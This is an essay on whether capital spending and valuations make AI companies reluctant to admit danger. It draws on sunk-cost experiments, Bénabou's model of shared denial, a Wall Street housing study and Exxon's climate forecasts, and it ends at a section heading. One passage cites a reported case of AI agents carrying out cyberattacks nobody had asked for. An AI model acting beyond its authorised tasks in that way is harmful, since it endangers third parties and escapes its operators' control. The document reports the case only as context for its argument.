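# How capital spending and company valuations affect the willingness to admit AI danger

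## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run very large data centres, on the makers of chips and power equipment, and on the shareholders and lenders who fund it all. Together these parties have committed trillions of dollars on the expectation that AI will keep improving and selling. Evidence that a system is dangerous puts that expectation at risk, since the usual responses (a delay, a withdrawal, a new law) reduce revenue. Critics of the industry, and some people who run it, believe the money makes companies and governments slower to accept such evidence, acknowledge it publicly and act on it.

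*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, an article by Mills (2026) for the news site Axios, gives a typical version of the claim. AI companies were then proposing more outside oversight and slower development, and Mills reported critics' reply that trillions of dollars in incentives to press on would always outweigh such concerns. She noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and faced pressure to justify the price with ever better models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made much the same point in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that "literally trillions of dollars per year" were at stake, which made it very difficult for civilisation to restrain AI at all. Few people have more to lose from such restraint than Amodei, so financial exposure evidently does not stop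 everyone from describing the problem in general terms.

### The four links

The broad claim does not specify whose money matters or what the reluctance consists of. Breaking it into four links makes it more definite, because each link can be false even if the others are true.

1. Someone has financial exposure: a person, firm or government would lose money if AI development slowed or a system came off the market.
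2. Accepting the evidence of danger would lower the value of what that party holds.
3. The people who would lose are the people who decide, or they can put pressure on those who do.
4. The prospect of loss changes what the deciders believe, say or do.

Exposure is the easiest of these to establish, from accounts and contracts. It is less obvious whether bad news about safety lowers the value of a holding. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of a year of stock market gains, which suggests that a real slowdown would lower share prices. But some alarming news may help a seller if buyers take danger as a sign of power, and strict rules can protect a large company from smaller rivals.

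The people who bear a company's financial risk often don't make its decisions. A pension saver with shares in a technology fund carries part of the risk but has no say over when a model goes on sale. Executives do have a say, and according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, their incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. If so, a company may move faster than its shareholders would choose.

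The last link covers three different effects that need not occur together. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an engineer who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, but also that resigning would barely change the odds. The job brings a very large salary and the company of important people, so the engineer keeps building with no illusions. Another engineer might look the same from outside, but the same salary might have produced a motivated belief, which a person holds partly because it is pleasant or profitable, without consciously lying.

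### The financial terms

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets. In AI, these assets are data centres, chips and power supply. West (2026) testified to the US Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had reported $130.65 billion of capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity in future years, and the customer often has to pay whether or not they use the capacity.

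A company's valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the latest price investors paid for part of it. If someone buys a tenth of a café for £20,000, the café has a valuation of £200,000, even though nobody has offered that much for it. The price depends mostly on expected profit. An article in the magazine Resources observed that most major AI companies were not yet profitable, and that investors were betting hundreds of billions of dollars on profits in the years and decades ahead. Because such valuations depend on expectations, they can fall by half in a week even if all the companies' machines still work.

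A stranded asset loses its value early because policy, technology or demand has changed. A diesel van is stranded, for example, if its city bans diesel vans a year after the owner buys it. Caldecott, in *Introduction to Special Issue*, notes that economists, accountants, regulators and investors define the term differently, and adopts a wide definition that includes any "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities". Environmental campaigners made the term famous by applying it to fossil fuel reserves, but Caldecott stresses that stranding is a regular part of economic growth, as when railways replaced canals. A data centre could be stranded by a safety rule, but also by a cheaper chip or a shortage of customers, so an investor who worries about stranding is not necessarily worried about evidence of danger.

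Impairment is how a company records the same event in its accounts. Under IFRS's *IAS 36 Impairment of Assets* (2026), an international accounting standard, a company may not value an asset in its accounts at more than it can recover by using or selling it. If the van is recorded at £20,000 and could now bring in £8,000 at most, the owner must record a loss of £12,000. A data centre can be impaired in the same way. A fall in a developer's valuation is a loss to its shareholders instead, because the developer does not record its own valuation as an asset.

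### Money already spent and money still at stake

A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. Someone who has paid £900 to repair an old car, and then learns that it needs £1,500 more, should compare only the £1,500 with what a working car is worth to them. ACT Wiki's *Sunk costs*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, gives the rule as "Sunk costs don't count". The page also treats as sunk any spending to which an organisation is already irrevocably committed, so a compute commitment with no way out is a sunk cost before the first payment is due. Some compute commitments can be cancelled. According to the market-data firm PitchBook (2026), either side can end Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, though an emergency move elsewhere would cost an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion. A decision made today should take into account both the cost of moving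 and the payments that Anthropic could still avoid.

A rational decision-maker should, however, weigh future profit. In an invented example, a developer has spent $10 billion on a model. Releasing it would earn a further $3 billion (R) after running costs, but tests point to a 10 per cent chance (p) of an accident that would cost the developer $5 billion (h) and outsiders $40 billion (H). The $10 billion is already spent, so it should not affect the decision. Release is profitable for the developer if R is greater than p × h, and here $3 billion far exceeds $0.5 billion. Leaving aside the benefit to users, release is good for everyone taken together only if R is greater than p × (h + H), which is $4.5 billion, so in this case it is not.

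A developer can go ahead with a dangerous release by at least three routes:

- It can leave out H, the harm to others. This is ordinary self-interest and needs no mistake about the facts.
- It can let the $10 billion back in. Had the expected earnings been only $0.3 billion, the developer would do better to shelve the model. A manager who releases it anyway, so that the $10 billion will not have been wasted, commits the sunk-cost error. Researchers call the pattern escalation of commitment.
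- It can talk down p. A manager who badly wants the release may come to believe that the chance of an accident is 2 per cent.

The distinction matters for policy. Suppose a new law made the developer pay for all the harm it caused. If it accurately put the risk at 10 per cent, it would expect to pay $4.5 billion against earnings of $3 billion, and would hold the model back. If it had persuaded itself that the risk was 2 per cent, it would expect to pay $0.9 billion and would release the model.

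People often lump all of this together as "sunk costs", and the confusion is understandable. A finished data centre is both a past expense and a source of future income. Because it already exists, carrying on costs less than starting afresh, which is a sound reason to carry on. Past spending can also be evidence, and a firm that has spent heavily on a fruitless project would be foolish to ignore that record when judging the project's chances (Prindle Institute, 2022). If the firm borrowed the money, it still has to repay the lender out of future revenue.

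Mills's article shows how easily sunk costs and expected profits can be confused. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years, and says that frontier developers will have to make a profit on that investment. Most of that money had not yet been spent, and companies could still decide not to spend it. To that extent it was not a sunk cost, and the pressure came from the profits and share prices that depended on continued growth. A researcher could test for a sunk-cost effect by comparing parties with the same prospects but different past spending, and for an effect of expected profits by comparing parties with the same past spending but different prospects.

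### What weak market incentives already explain

Much of the reluctance that critics describe would exist even without any sunk-cost error or wishful thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the general incentives. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a developer's costs do not include all the harm its product does to society, and companies may have too little reason to invest in reducing that harm. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Governments face a similar trade-off when they see AI as a matter of national strength and suspect that other countries are taking fewer precautions.

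Market pressure can sometimes favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model provider, which is in the position of a frontier developer, may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of the safety it supplies. The result is theoretical, and all the firms in the model see their situation clearly.

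These incentives are the main rival explanation for the conduct. They would affect even a small company with little invested and a modest valuation, as long as it had competitors. The claim about financial exposure adds to this explanation only if reluctance to admit danger grows with the amount at stake, or if people with a financial stake misjudge the evidence itself.

### Three grades of acknowledgement

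"Admitting danger" can mean a general warning that AI may be dangerous, a specific admission that a particular deployed or planned system is unsafe, or a costly act, in which a company gives up revenue by delaying, withdrawing or limiting a system because of evidence of danger. If financial exposure makes companies reluctant to admit danger, they should be least reluctant to give general warnings and most reluctant to take costly action.

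A general warning names no product, so it gives customers no reason to switch to a competitor and gives a claimant's lawyer little to quote. Any damage is spread across the industry. A specific admission damages the speaker, but the size of the loss is uncertain because customers may forgive and regulators may do nothing, whereas a costly act makes the loss certain.

In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing faster than companies could make it safe, and he called for a slower pace. His leading example was a swarm of OpenAI's agents that carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That admission goes beyond a general warning, but it concerns past events and does not describe any product then on sale as unsafe. He also committed Anthropic,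 whatever others did, to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. This access takes away some of the company's control and may produce awkward findings, but it does not in itself reduce revenue. He left the slowdown to coordination among companies and governments, which would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) pointed to this gap, remarking that Amodei is very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. This is a slightly unfair test of sincerity, because postponing a share sale makes no model safer and a listed company can still hold a product back. A better test is whether Anthropic has delayed or restricted models when doing so hurt its business.

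The grades can also mislead. Admitting a fault in a retired model costs almost nothing, while a general warning that persuades legislators could cost the speaker a great deal. Companies can also present an ordinary technical delay as a sacrifice for safety. A decision should count as a costly act only if it has a date, a finding that prompted it and an estimate of the revenue lost.

### What would count against the claim

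The most direct evidence against the claim would be parties with a lot of money at stake acting against their financial interests. In November 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If the details bear this out, the claim that financial exposure makes companies less willing to admit danger is weaker, at least for Anthropic. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on Anthropic's beliefs, which financial exposure would tend to distort if the claim is right.

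The claim would also be weaker if people with no financial stake were just as dismissive of the danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, offers material for this comparison, although he wrote it to show that company warnings are not a marketing ploy. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander concludes that people inside AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than those who never joined or have since left. This does not show whether they are less likely to, because the survey has no matched group of company staff and companies do not recruit at random. Amodei, for example, was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked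 in technology. Alexander also lists people who spoke out at personal risk, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement clause on leaving OpenAI although it could have cost him $2 million in shares. Such cases show that a financial stake does not silence everyone, but they are little evidence about the colleagues who stayed.

Cynical motives might also lead companies to warn about danger. Alexander describes critics who think that companies talk about catastrophe to advertise their products' power, to distract from present harms or to obtain rules that shut out competitors. An analysis from Fudan University reports that observers linked an Anthropic call for a slowdown to the company's plans to sell shares, because it had reportedly filed for the sale days earlier. If these critics are right, money should produce more warnings, but the claim examined here predicts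 fewer. Someone who accepts both views can explain any number of warnings, so counting warnings can't prove that person wrong. Specific admissions and costly acts are better evidence, since a financially exposed company would have little reason to offer them under either view.

The most informative test would compare cases where the evidence of danger is the same but the money at stake differs. It could compare two developers with the same test result and different sums at stake, or one developer before and after its valuation multiplied. Outsiders can seldom make these comparisons because they lack the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private. The public record is therefore the same whether a company found nothing or found a problem and didn't disclose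 it.

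## Research on sunk costs and motivated belief, 1976 to the present

A manager who keeps paying for a failing project may be trying not to look wasteful, or may have come to believe that the project will succeed. Psychologists began running experiments on such decisions in the 1970s. Economists later modelled how a false belief could spread among people who all stand to lose from the truth, and one team looked for such beliefs in the house purchases of Wall Street staff. The research deals with theatre tickets, hypothetical aircraft and mortgages, so its relevance to AI depends on how similar decisions about AI are to these.

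### Experiments on escalation

Research on escalation of commitment goes back to Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). In his experiment, business school students made an investment decision, learned the outcome, and then decided how much more to invest. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) summarises the result: students who felt responsible for a decision that had lost money put more into the same option than students whose decision had paid off, even though a loss is normally a reason to change course. Arkes and Blumer's explanation is that stopping would mean admitting that the earlier money was wasted, and investing more postpones that admission.

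FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Staw's result. Białek and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2021, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022. Two attempts are not many, but they are a reason for caution about the idea that personal responsibility makes people escalate their commitment.

Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of past spending with real money. They took the first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 and randomly charged them $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. They dropped six buyers who had come as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. All of them already had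 tickets, so the price should have made no difference to attendance. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

This famous result is weaker than its reputation suggests. The groups had fewer than 20 people each, and the differences were statistically significant only in one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. The group given a $7 discount had paid much less than the group given a $2 discount, yet went to the theatre about as often. If the sunk-cost effect grew steadily with the sum spent, those two groups should have differed. So it would be rash to assume that a trillion dollars of past spending distorts judgement a thousand times as much as a billion.

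The questionnaire studies in the same paper found much larger effects. Students imagined that they were president of an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 per cent complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 per cent of the funds. When another 60 students considered spending $1 million on the same plane, with the same rival but nothing yet invested, only 10 said yes. The answers were the same when the price of starting was $10 million.

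Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already invested gave it 41 per cent on average, and those who had not gave it 34 per cent. This is relevant to the question of danger because it suggests that past spending can change people's estimate of a project's prospects as well as their willingness to pay. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led students to continue or whether students became optimistic after deciding to continue.

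In a later experiment, reported in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told half of their participants exactly how likely the project was to succeed, which left little room for wishful estimates. These participants still showed the sunk-cost effect. A developer's managers could therefore read a safety test correctly and still press on because they had already spent so much, and better evidence would not correct that error.

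Training seems to offer limited protection against the sunk cost fallacy. Arkes and Blumer gave students a choice between two ski trips they had already paid for, one of which had cost more but promised less enjoyment. About a third chose the more expensive trip whether or not they had studied economics, including in a class that had covered sunk costs earlier that term. More recent work is divided on whether reflection helps. The reference entry *Sunk cost fallacy* cites a 2021 study by Ronayne and colleagues in which people with a greater capacity for reflection were less prone to the error, while Białek and colleagues found in the same year that escalation was unrelated to reflection or skill with numbers.

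Politicians and executives also use sunk costs to persuade other people. Arkes and Blumer quote a US senator who said in 1981 that ending a project after $1.1 billion of spending would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". They note that he may have had other motives, but he evidently expected the argument to work. A nuclear industry executive said more frankly that he planned to start building plants before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop the industry once it had "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". An AI company could follow the same plan with data centres, in which case its managers would be relying on regulators to commit the sunk cost fallacy rather than committing it themselves.

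### When persisting makes sense

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), objecting in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that what looks like the sunk-cost error is often rational, because past spending carries information, because reputation matters, and because money and time are limited. Each of these reasons would justify some decisions by AI companies.

*Mnemonomics*, a theoretical paper, considers an investor who has forgotten the original forecast for a project. The amount already spent is a clue to how promising the project looked at the time, so the investor should give it some weight. A board that inherited a half-finished data centre could reason the same way if the people who had planned it were gone. This reasoning would be much weaker after a worrying safety test, because the planners did not have the result when they approved the spending.

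A company that abandons projects may also gain a reputation for poor judgement or unreliability. If an AI developer cancelled a large order for chips, its suppliers might ask for stricter terms next time. A rational manager would take that into account, so persisting with a project to protect the company's reputation can be rational. But it can also harm everyone else, because the same concern gives the company a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model. Admitting the danger would also make its earlier decisions look bad.

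Limits on money and time matter most to a developer that cannot afford to start again. If it has spent nearly all its funds on one model, finishing that model may be the only way to stay in business. It can also make sense to finish a half-built data centre when demand is uncertain and the remaining cost is small, because the developer can decide later how to use it.

Arkes and Blumer describe a case in which past investment properly encouraged more production. In the 1880s Thomas Edison's lamp factory was not working at full capacity. He raised output by 25 per cent, which added only 2 per cent to his costs, and sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the average cost of making a lamp. Because the factory was already paid for, each extra lamp still brought in more than it added to his costs, though his associates thought the plan foolish. A finished data centre can likewise be worth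 running at prices that would not have justified building it.

A newer defence of persistence applies to choices with no clear best answer. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie argue, according to the business school IESE, that people often have incomplete preferences and that sticking with a choice gives them consistency and stability. This argument could excuse a laboratory that stays with one of two equally promising research methods.

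These arguments apply to decisions to keep funding, building or researching, but they do not justify giving a bad test result less weight than it deserves. A developer may have excellent reasons to finish training a model without having any reason to believe it is safe, and managers who make both judgments can easily confuse them.

### How a stake changes the reading of bad news

Some experiments vary what people would like to be true, rather than what they have already spent as in sunk-cost experiments. This is closer to the position of someone whose shares depend on AI's future. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews several of these experiments. In two studies, one by Eil and Rao and one by Möbius and colleagues, participants repeatedly received information about how their IQ scores ranked against other people's. They revised their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after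 good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the rank was assigned at random and so did not reflect anything about the participants.

An experiment by Mayraz, which Bénabou also cites, comes closest to testing whether a financial stake changes what people believe. The experimenter assigned participants to buy or sell at a future price and paid them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still varied systematically with whether they would gain from a high or a low price. Because the roles were assigned, this difference could not have come from optimists choosing to be sellers. In an AI company, a similar difference could come from self-selection, since people who expect AI to go well are more likely to join and to keep their shares.

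Motivated belief also affects professionals. Choi and Lou, in another study that Bénabou describes, found that mutual fund managers traded more confidently after a good year but did not become correspondingly less confident after a bad one. This one-sided learning hurt their later returns. Fund managers get clear, frequent feedback from prices. Feedback about the safety of an AI system is usually slower and easier to dispute, which leaves more room for interpretation.

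### Bénabou's model of shared denial

Colleagues might limit the harm from one person's wishful thinking by correcting it. Bénabou's model describes when they will do this and when they will join in instead. In the model, a whole group can end up ignoring a warning even though everyone sees the same evidence, nobody punishes dissent, and each person does what is best for them given their feelings about the future.

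An invented AI developer makes the model easier to follow. Its staff hold shares they cannot sell. Each of them can carry on working on a new system, at a personal cost *c*, or stop. The value of the work is θ, which is positive (θ<sub>H</sub>) if the system is sound and negative (θ<sub>L</sub>) if it is dangerous, because more work on a dangerous system adds to the eventual losses. Each person's final payoff is:

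θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × average work of the others]

Work counts as 1 and stopping as 0. The number α is the weight of a person's own choice, and 1 − α is the weight of what everyone else does. Events then run as follows:

1. A test result arrives and everyone sees it. Beforehand, they all gave a good result the probability *q*.
2. If the result is bad, each person either accepts it or denies it. Denial includes explaining the result away, avoiding the subject and forgetting.
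3. Each person decides whether to carry on working. While they wait for the outcome, hope is pleasant and dread is unpleasant, and the number *s* measures how much these feelings matter to them.
4. The outcome arrives, and it depends on the true state of the system.

People who know that they tend to dismiss bad news can't fully trust their own good impression. In the main version of the model, a habitual denier therefore returns to the earlier belief, *q*, as if the test had never happened, rather than becoming certain that all is well. Denial preserves that hope, but it also leads the denier to do work that will probably lose money.

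Whether denial is worthwhile depends on other people. If colleagues ignore the bad result and carry on, the losses grow, which makes the truth more painful to accept and denial more attractive. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If colleagues' optimism does some good even when the news is bad, as in a losing sports team, the truth is easier to bear and people tend to have less need to deny it.

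The central condition of the paper is:

(1 − *q*)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>)

The left-hand side is the gap between the good and the bad state, multiplied by the probability of bad news, and the right-hand side is the loss each person suffers from colleagues' denial. When the condition holds, there is a range of *s* in which either general realism or general denial could sustain itself in the same group. This requires that disaster seemed unlikely beforehand and would be costly, and that people depend heavily on one another's decisions.

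Suppose that *q* is 0.9, α is 0.5, and the work is worth 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, in millions of dollars per person. Working costs 0.2, *s* is 0.6, denial itself costs nothing and nobody discounts the future. The left-hand side is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the condition holds. After a bad test result, a person can expect these totals, with feelings included:

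| | Person accepts the result | Person denies the result |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | 0 | −0.10 |
| Colleagues deny it | −0.80 | −0.72 |

If colleagues accept the result, everyone stops and a realist loses nothing. A lone denier would spend $0.2 million on work and lose $0.5 million at the end, which outweighs the $0.6 million that hope is worth, so accepting is better. If colleagues deny the result, a realist loses $0.5 million through the colleagues' work and suffers dread equivalent to another $0.3 million while waiting. A denier spends $0.2 million and loses the full $1 million, but enjoys hope worth $0.48 million. Denial is now slightly better for each person, although everyone ends up $1.2 million poorer than if they had all accepted the result.

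The outcome depends on the payoffs. If a person's payoff depended only on their own work, accepting would give 0 and denying −0.6, so nobody would deny. If instead the good state were worth 2, with everything else as before, denial would give the higher payoff even among realists and would become the only stable outcome. The evidence of danger is the same in both cases. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that a high valuation can make a company less willing to accept bad news, although the basic model contains no sunk costs.

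A larger possible loss can either end collective denial or cause it. If the loss in the bad state rose from 1 to 1.5, denial would break down in this example, because people would stand to lose too much by continuing. Bénabou shows that when people's outcomes depend more on one another, worse news can instead push a realistic group into denial. A law that increased a developer's liability might therefore make its staff more careful, or make them more inclined to avoid thinking about the danger.

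In the example, collective denial also could not last if the staff had initially put the chance of a bad result above about one in six. The model therefore fits an organisation surprised by danger better than one whose founders expected it, and the leaders of some AI developers had warned of serious risks before they had anything to sell.

#### Past investment, managers and regulators

In a second version, Bénabou adds past investment. Investors hold assets that they produced before the bad news and cannot sell until the end, and they can choose to produce more. The more an investor already holds, the stronger the incentive to ignore the news, because accepting it means marking down the whole holding. From outside, this looks like throwing good money after bad, but the cause is the value the assets might still have, and the effect depends on the owner being unable to sell. Unsold shares held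 by AI companies' staff would be a holding of this kind.

Bénabou reports that before the energy company Enron collapsed, its employees had on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and that most never moved the money, although they could have at nearly any point. In the 2008 financial crisis, employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 per cent of its stock until the last day. People who knew these companies were unsound would have had good reason to sell.

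The model also predicts that beliefs spread mainly downwards in an organisation. Workers can lose their jobs if managers are too optimistic, while managers lose little if workers try too hard. Bad judgement at the top therefore makes the truth worse for those below, which gives them more reason to avoid it. Bénabou extends the argument to regulators and politicians, whose careers suffer in a crash. They should normally restrain a boom, but if it has already gone so far that large losses are unavoidable, they too may start to believe it will end well and fail to limit the damage.

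All of this is theory. Bénabou wrote that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. In the model, realism and denial can sometimes both sustain themselves under the same financial exposure, so one company's frankness or evasiveness cannot refute or confirm it. A fairer test is whether denial becomes more common across many companies as the potential payoff grows or as it becomes harder to exit.

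### What Wall Street staff did with their own homes

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used property records to test the common assumption that Wall Street had known the US housing crash was coming and had sold bad mortgages anyway. They reasoned that because a home is a large part of most households' wealth, people have a strong incentive to make the right decision about buying or selling one, whatever their employer rewards them for. Someone who expected a crash would have sold a house, or at least not bought a second one.

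The researchers drew 400 names from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference on securitisation, the business of bundling loans such as mortgages into tradable securities. Most were mid-level managers who issued, priced or bought mortgage securities. The two comparison groups were 400 share analysts who worked for similar firms but did not cover housebuilders, and 400 lawyers outside property law, matched to the securitisation staff by age and location. The researchers then tracked every home the three groups bought or sold from 2000 to 2010.

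The securitisation staff did not leave the housing market early. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, against 4.4 among the analysts and 6.0 among the lawyers. They also bought more second or more expensive homes that year, making 12.1 such purchases per 100 homeowners, against 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The gap with the analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

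The securitisation staff's home trading cost them money. Compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, they did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts by the end of 2010. Within the securitisation group, those who issued and sold the securities did about 6 points worse than those who bought them. Critics had most suspected the sellers of knowing the truth, so this is strong evidence against the idea that they were secretly preparing for a crash.

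The staff may have bought homes simply because they had become richer. The incomes they stated on mortgage applications rose by 37 per cent from 2000–2003 to 2004–2006, compared with 16 per cent for the analysts. But staff who expected a crash should also have expected their bonuses to end, and so should have bought cheaper homes relative to their pay. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did. The average purchase cost 3.2 times the buyer's income before the boom and 3.4 times during it, though the income data are rough.

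The study has other limits. It lacked data on the managers' whole finances, so some may have bet against housing in other ways, although such bets were difficult and expensive. It covered mid-level managers, not chief executives. The managers were not subprime borrowers, and they might have distrusted subprime loans while trusting the housing market as a whole. Even someone who weighed all the available information correctly might have missed the bubble.

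The study does not prove that their jobs made the staff optimistic, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been drawn to the mortgage business. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also looked at property lawyers, who knew the housing market but worked outside securitisation. The lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. This fits the idea that knowledge helps only people without a stake, but the lawyers may have differed from the managers in many other ways.

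Bénabou cites work by Foote and colleagues, who found that banks kept many mortgage securities on their own books and suffered huge losses. The banks' analysts understood fairly well what would happen to the securities if house prices fell, but they thought a serious fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop across the country. Their mistake was about probability, and an AI developer's staff would also have the most room to fool themselves about how likely a dangerous model is to cause harm.

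### Telling concealment from sincere error

People who conceal their beliefs should say one thing in public and do another in private. If Wall Street staff had been lying about housing, their own property records should have shown it. Bénabou similarly argues that employees who only pretend to agree with the boss should show their real beliefs when nobody is watching, and in many corporate failures they did not. Internal documents can also contradict public statements, as Exxon's climate forecasts did.

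Responses to private warnings can help distinguish deception from sincere belief. A leader who is deceiving the public still needs accurate information and should welcome it in confidence. Yet Bénabou cites a memo from an Enron vice-president that the company's chairman ignored, and warnings from a US Federal Reserve governor that the Fed's chairman ignored, both with serious consequences. If an AI executive hid a dangerous test result but quietly restricted the model, deception would be the better explanation. An executive who dismissed the result even in private would seem more likely to believe the model was safe, or not to care about the harm.

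The housing test is harder to apply to AI. A mortgage trader who expected house prices to crash could protect himself by selling a house. An AI employee who expects a model to harm other people may still expect the company's shares to rise, and can consistently keep them. Someone who fears human extinction gains nothing by selling. Many employees also face limits on when they can sell. Share sales would therefore reveal beliefs only about dangers that threaten the company's value, such as a costly accident or a forced withdrawal, and only among people who are free to trade.

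Lying and sincere error also need different remedies. Penalties for false statements deter people who know the truth, but do little about people who believe what they say. For sincere error, it is more useful to give the decision, or at least the reading of the evidence, to someone who does not lose money when the answer is bad. Bénabou's model also supports legal protection for whistle-blowers, provided it exists before the bad news arrives, because a group already in denial may be unanimous in not wanting to listen. Cheng and colleagues doubt that changes to pay, such as making staff hold more restricted stock, would be enough to prevent another crisis. In Bénabou's model, such a change could even make matters worse, because staff would hold more stock they cannot sell.

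## Fossil fuels up to 2015: from Exxon's forecasts to unburnable reserves

The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil after a merger in 1999, is an unusually good case for comparing what a company knew with what it told the public. Its scientists began giving managers forecasts of global warming in 1977. Journalists and researchers have since published many of these forecasts, and enough years have passed to check them against the temperature record. Exxon also stood to lose money if governments acted on its scientists' findings.

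### What Exxon's scientists projected

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company staff for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16 forecasts in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

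The researchers compared the rate of warming in each forecast with the observed rate from its publication up to 2019. They counted a forecast as accurate if the difference was within statistical error. Ten of the 16 (63 per cent) were accurate, while two predicted too much warming and four too little. Several forecasts were versions of the same graph with higher or lower emissions. If each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 (83 per cent) were accurate. In a second test, the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide levels, and 12 of the 16 forecasts passed.

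On average, the forecasts predicted 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C in 18 academic and government forecasts from 1970 to 2007. Supran and colleagues gave each forecast a skill score, where 100 per cent is a perfect match with observed temperatures and zero is no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. Forecasts from the company's own models averaged 72 per cent. The better-known forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

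Exxon's scientists published some of the forecasts in journals and books, but managers could see them more easily than the public could. In 1982 Exxon's research company circulated a briefing marked as proprietary widely among managers, with a forecast that scored 82 per cent for skill. Between 1979 and 1985 company scientists estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, announced the detection in 1995.

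Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check their choice of quotations, but anyone can repeat their comparison of Exxon's forecasts with the temperature record.

### What the company told the public

According to a 1988 internal Exxon memo, the company's public strategy was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 Lee Raymond, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models "simply are not that good". In 1982 Exxon had forecast a difference of 1.3 °C.

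Exxon's scientists were about as confident in their forecasts as scientists elsewhere. Supran and colleagues calculate an average uncertainty of plus or minus 21 per cent in the company's forecasts, compared with 16 per cent in academic ones. None of the company documents suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

The 1988 memo is hard to explain as sincere error, because it describes a plan for what to stress in public. The evidence about what individual executives believed is weaker. The people who gave the speeches had not made the forecasts, and Raymond may have distrusted his own scientists, much as Enron's chairman ignored a private warning. An executive in 1985 also could not know which forecasts would prove right. The documents show that the company had good information and played it down, but not how many of its leaders privately believed that information.

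### The carbon budget

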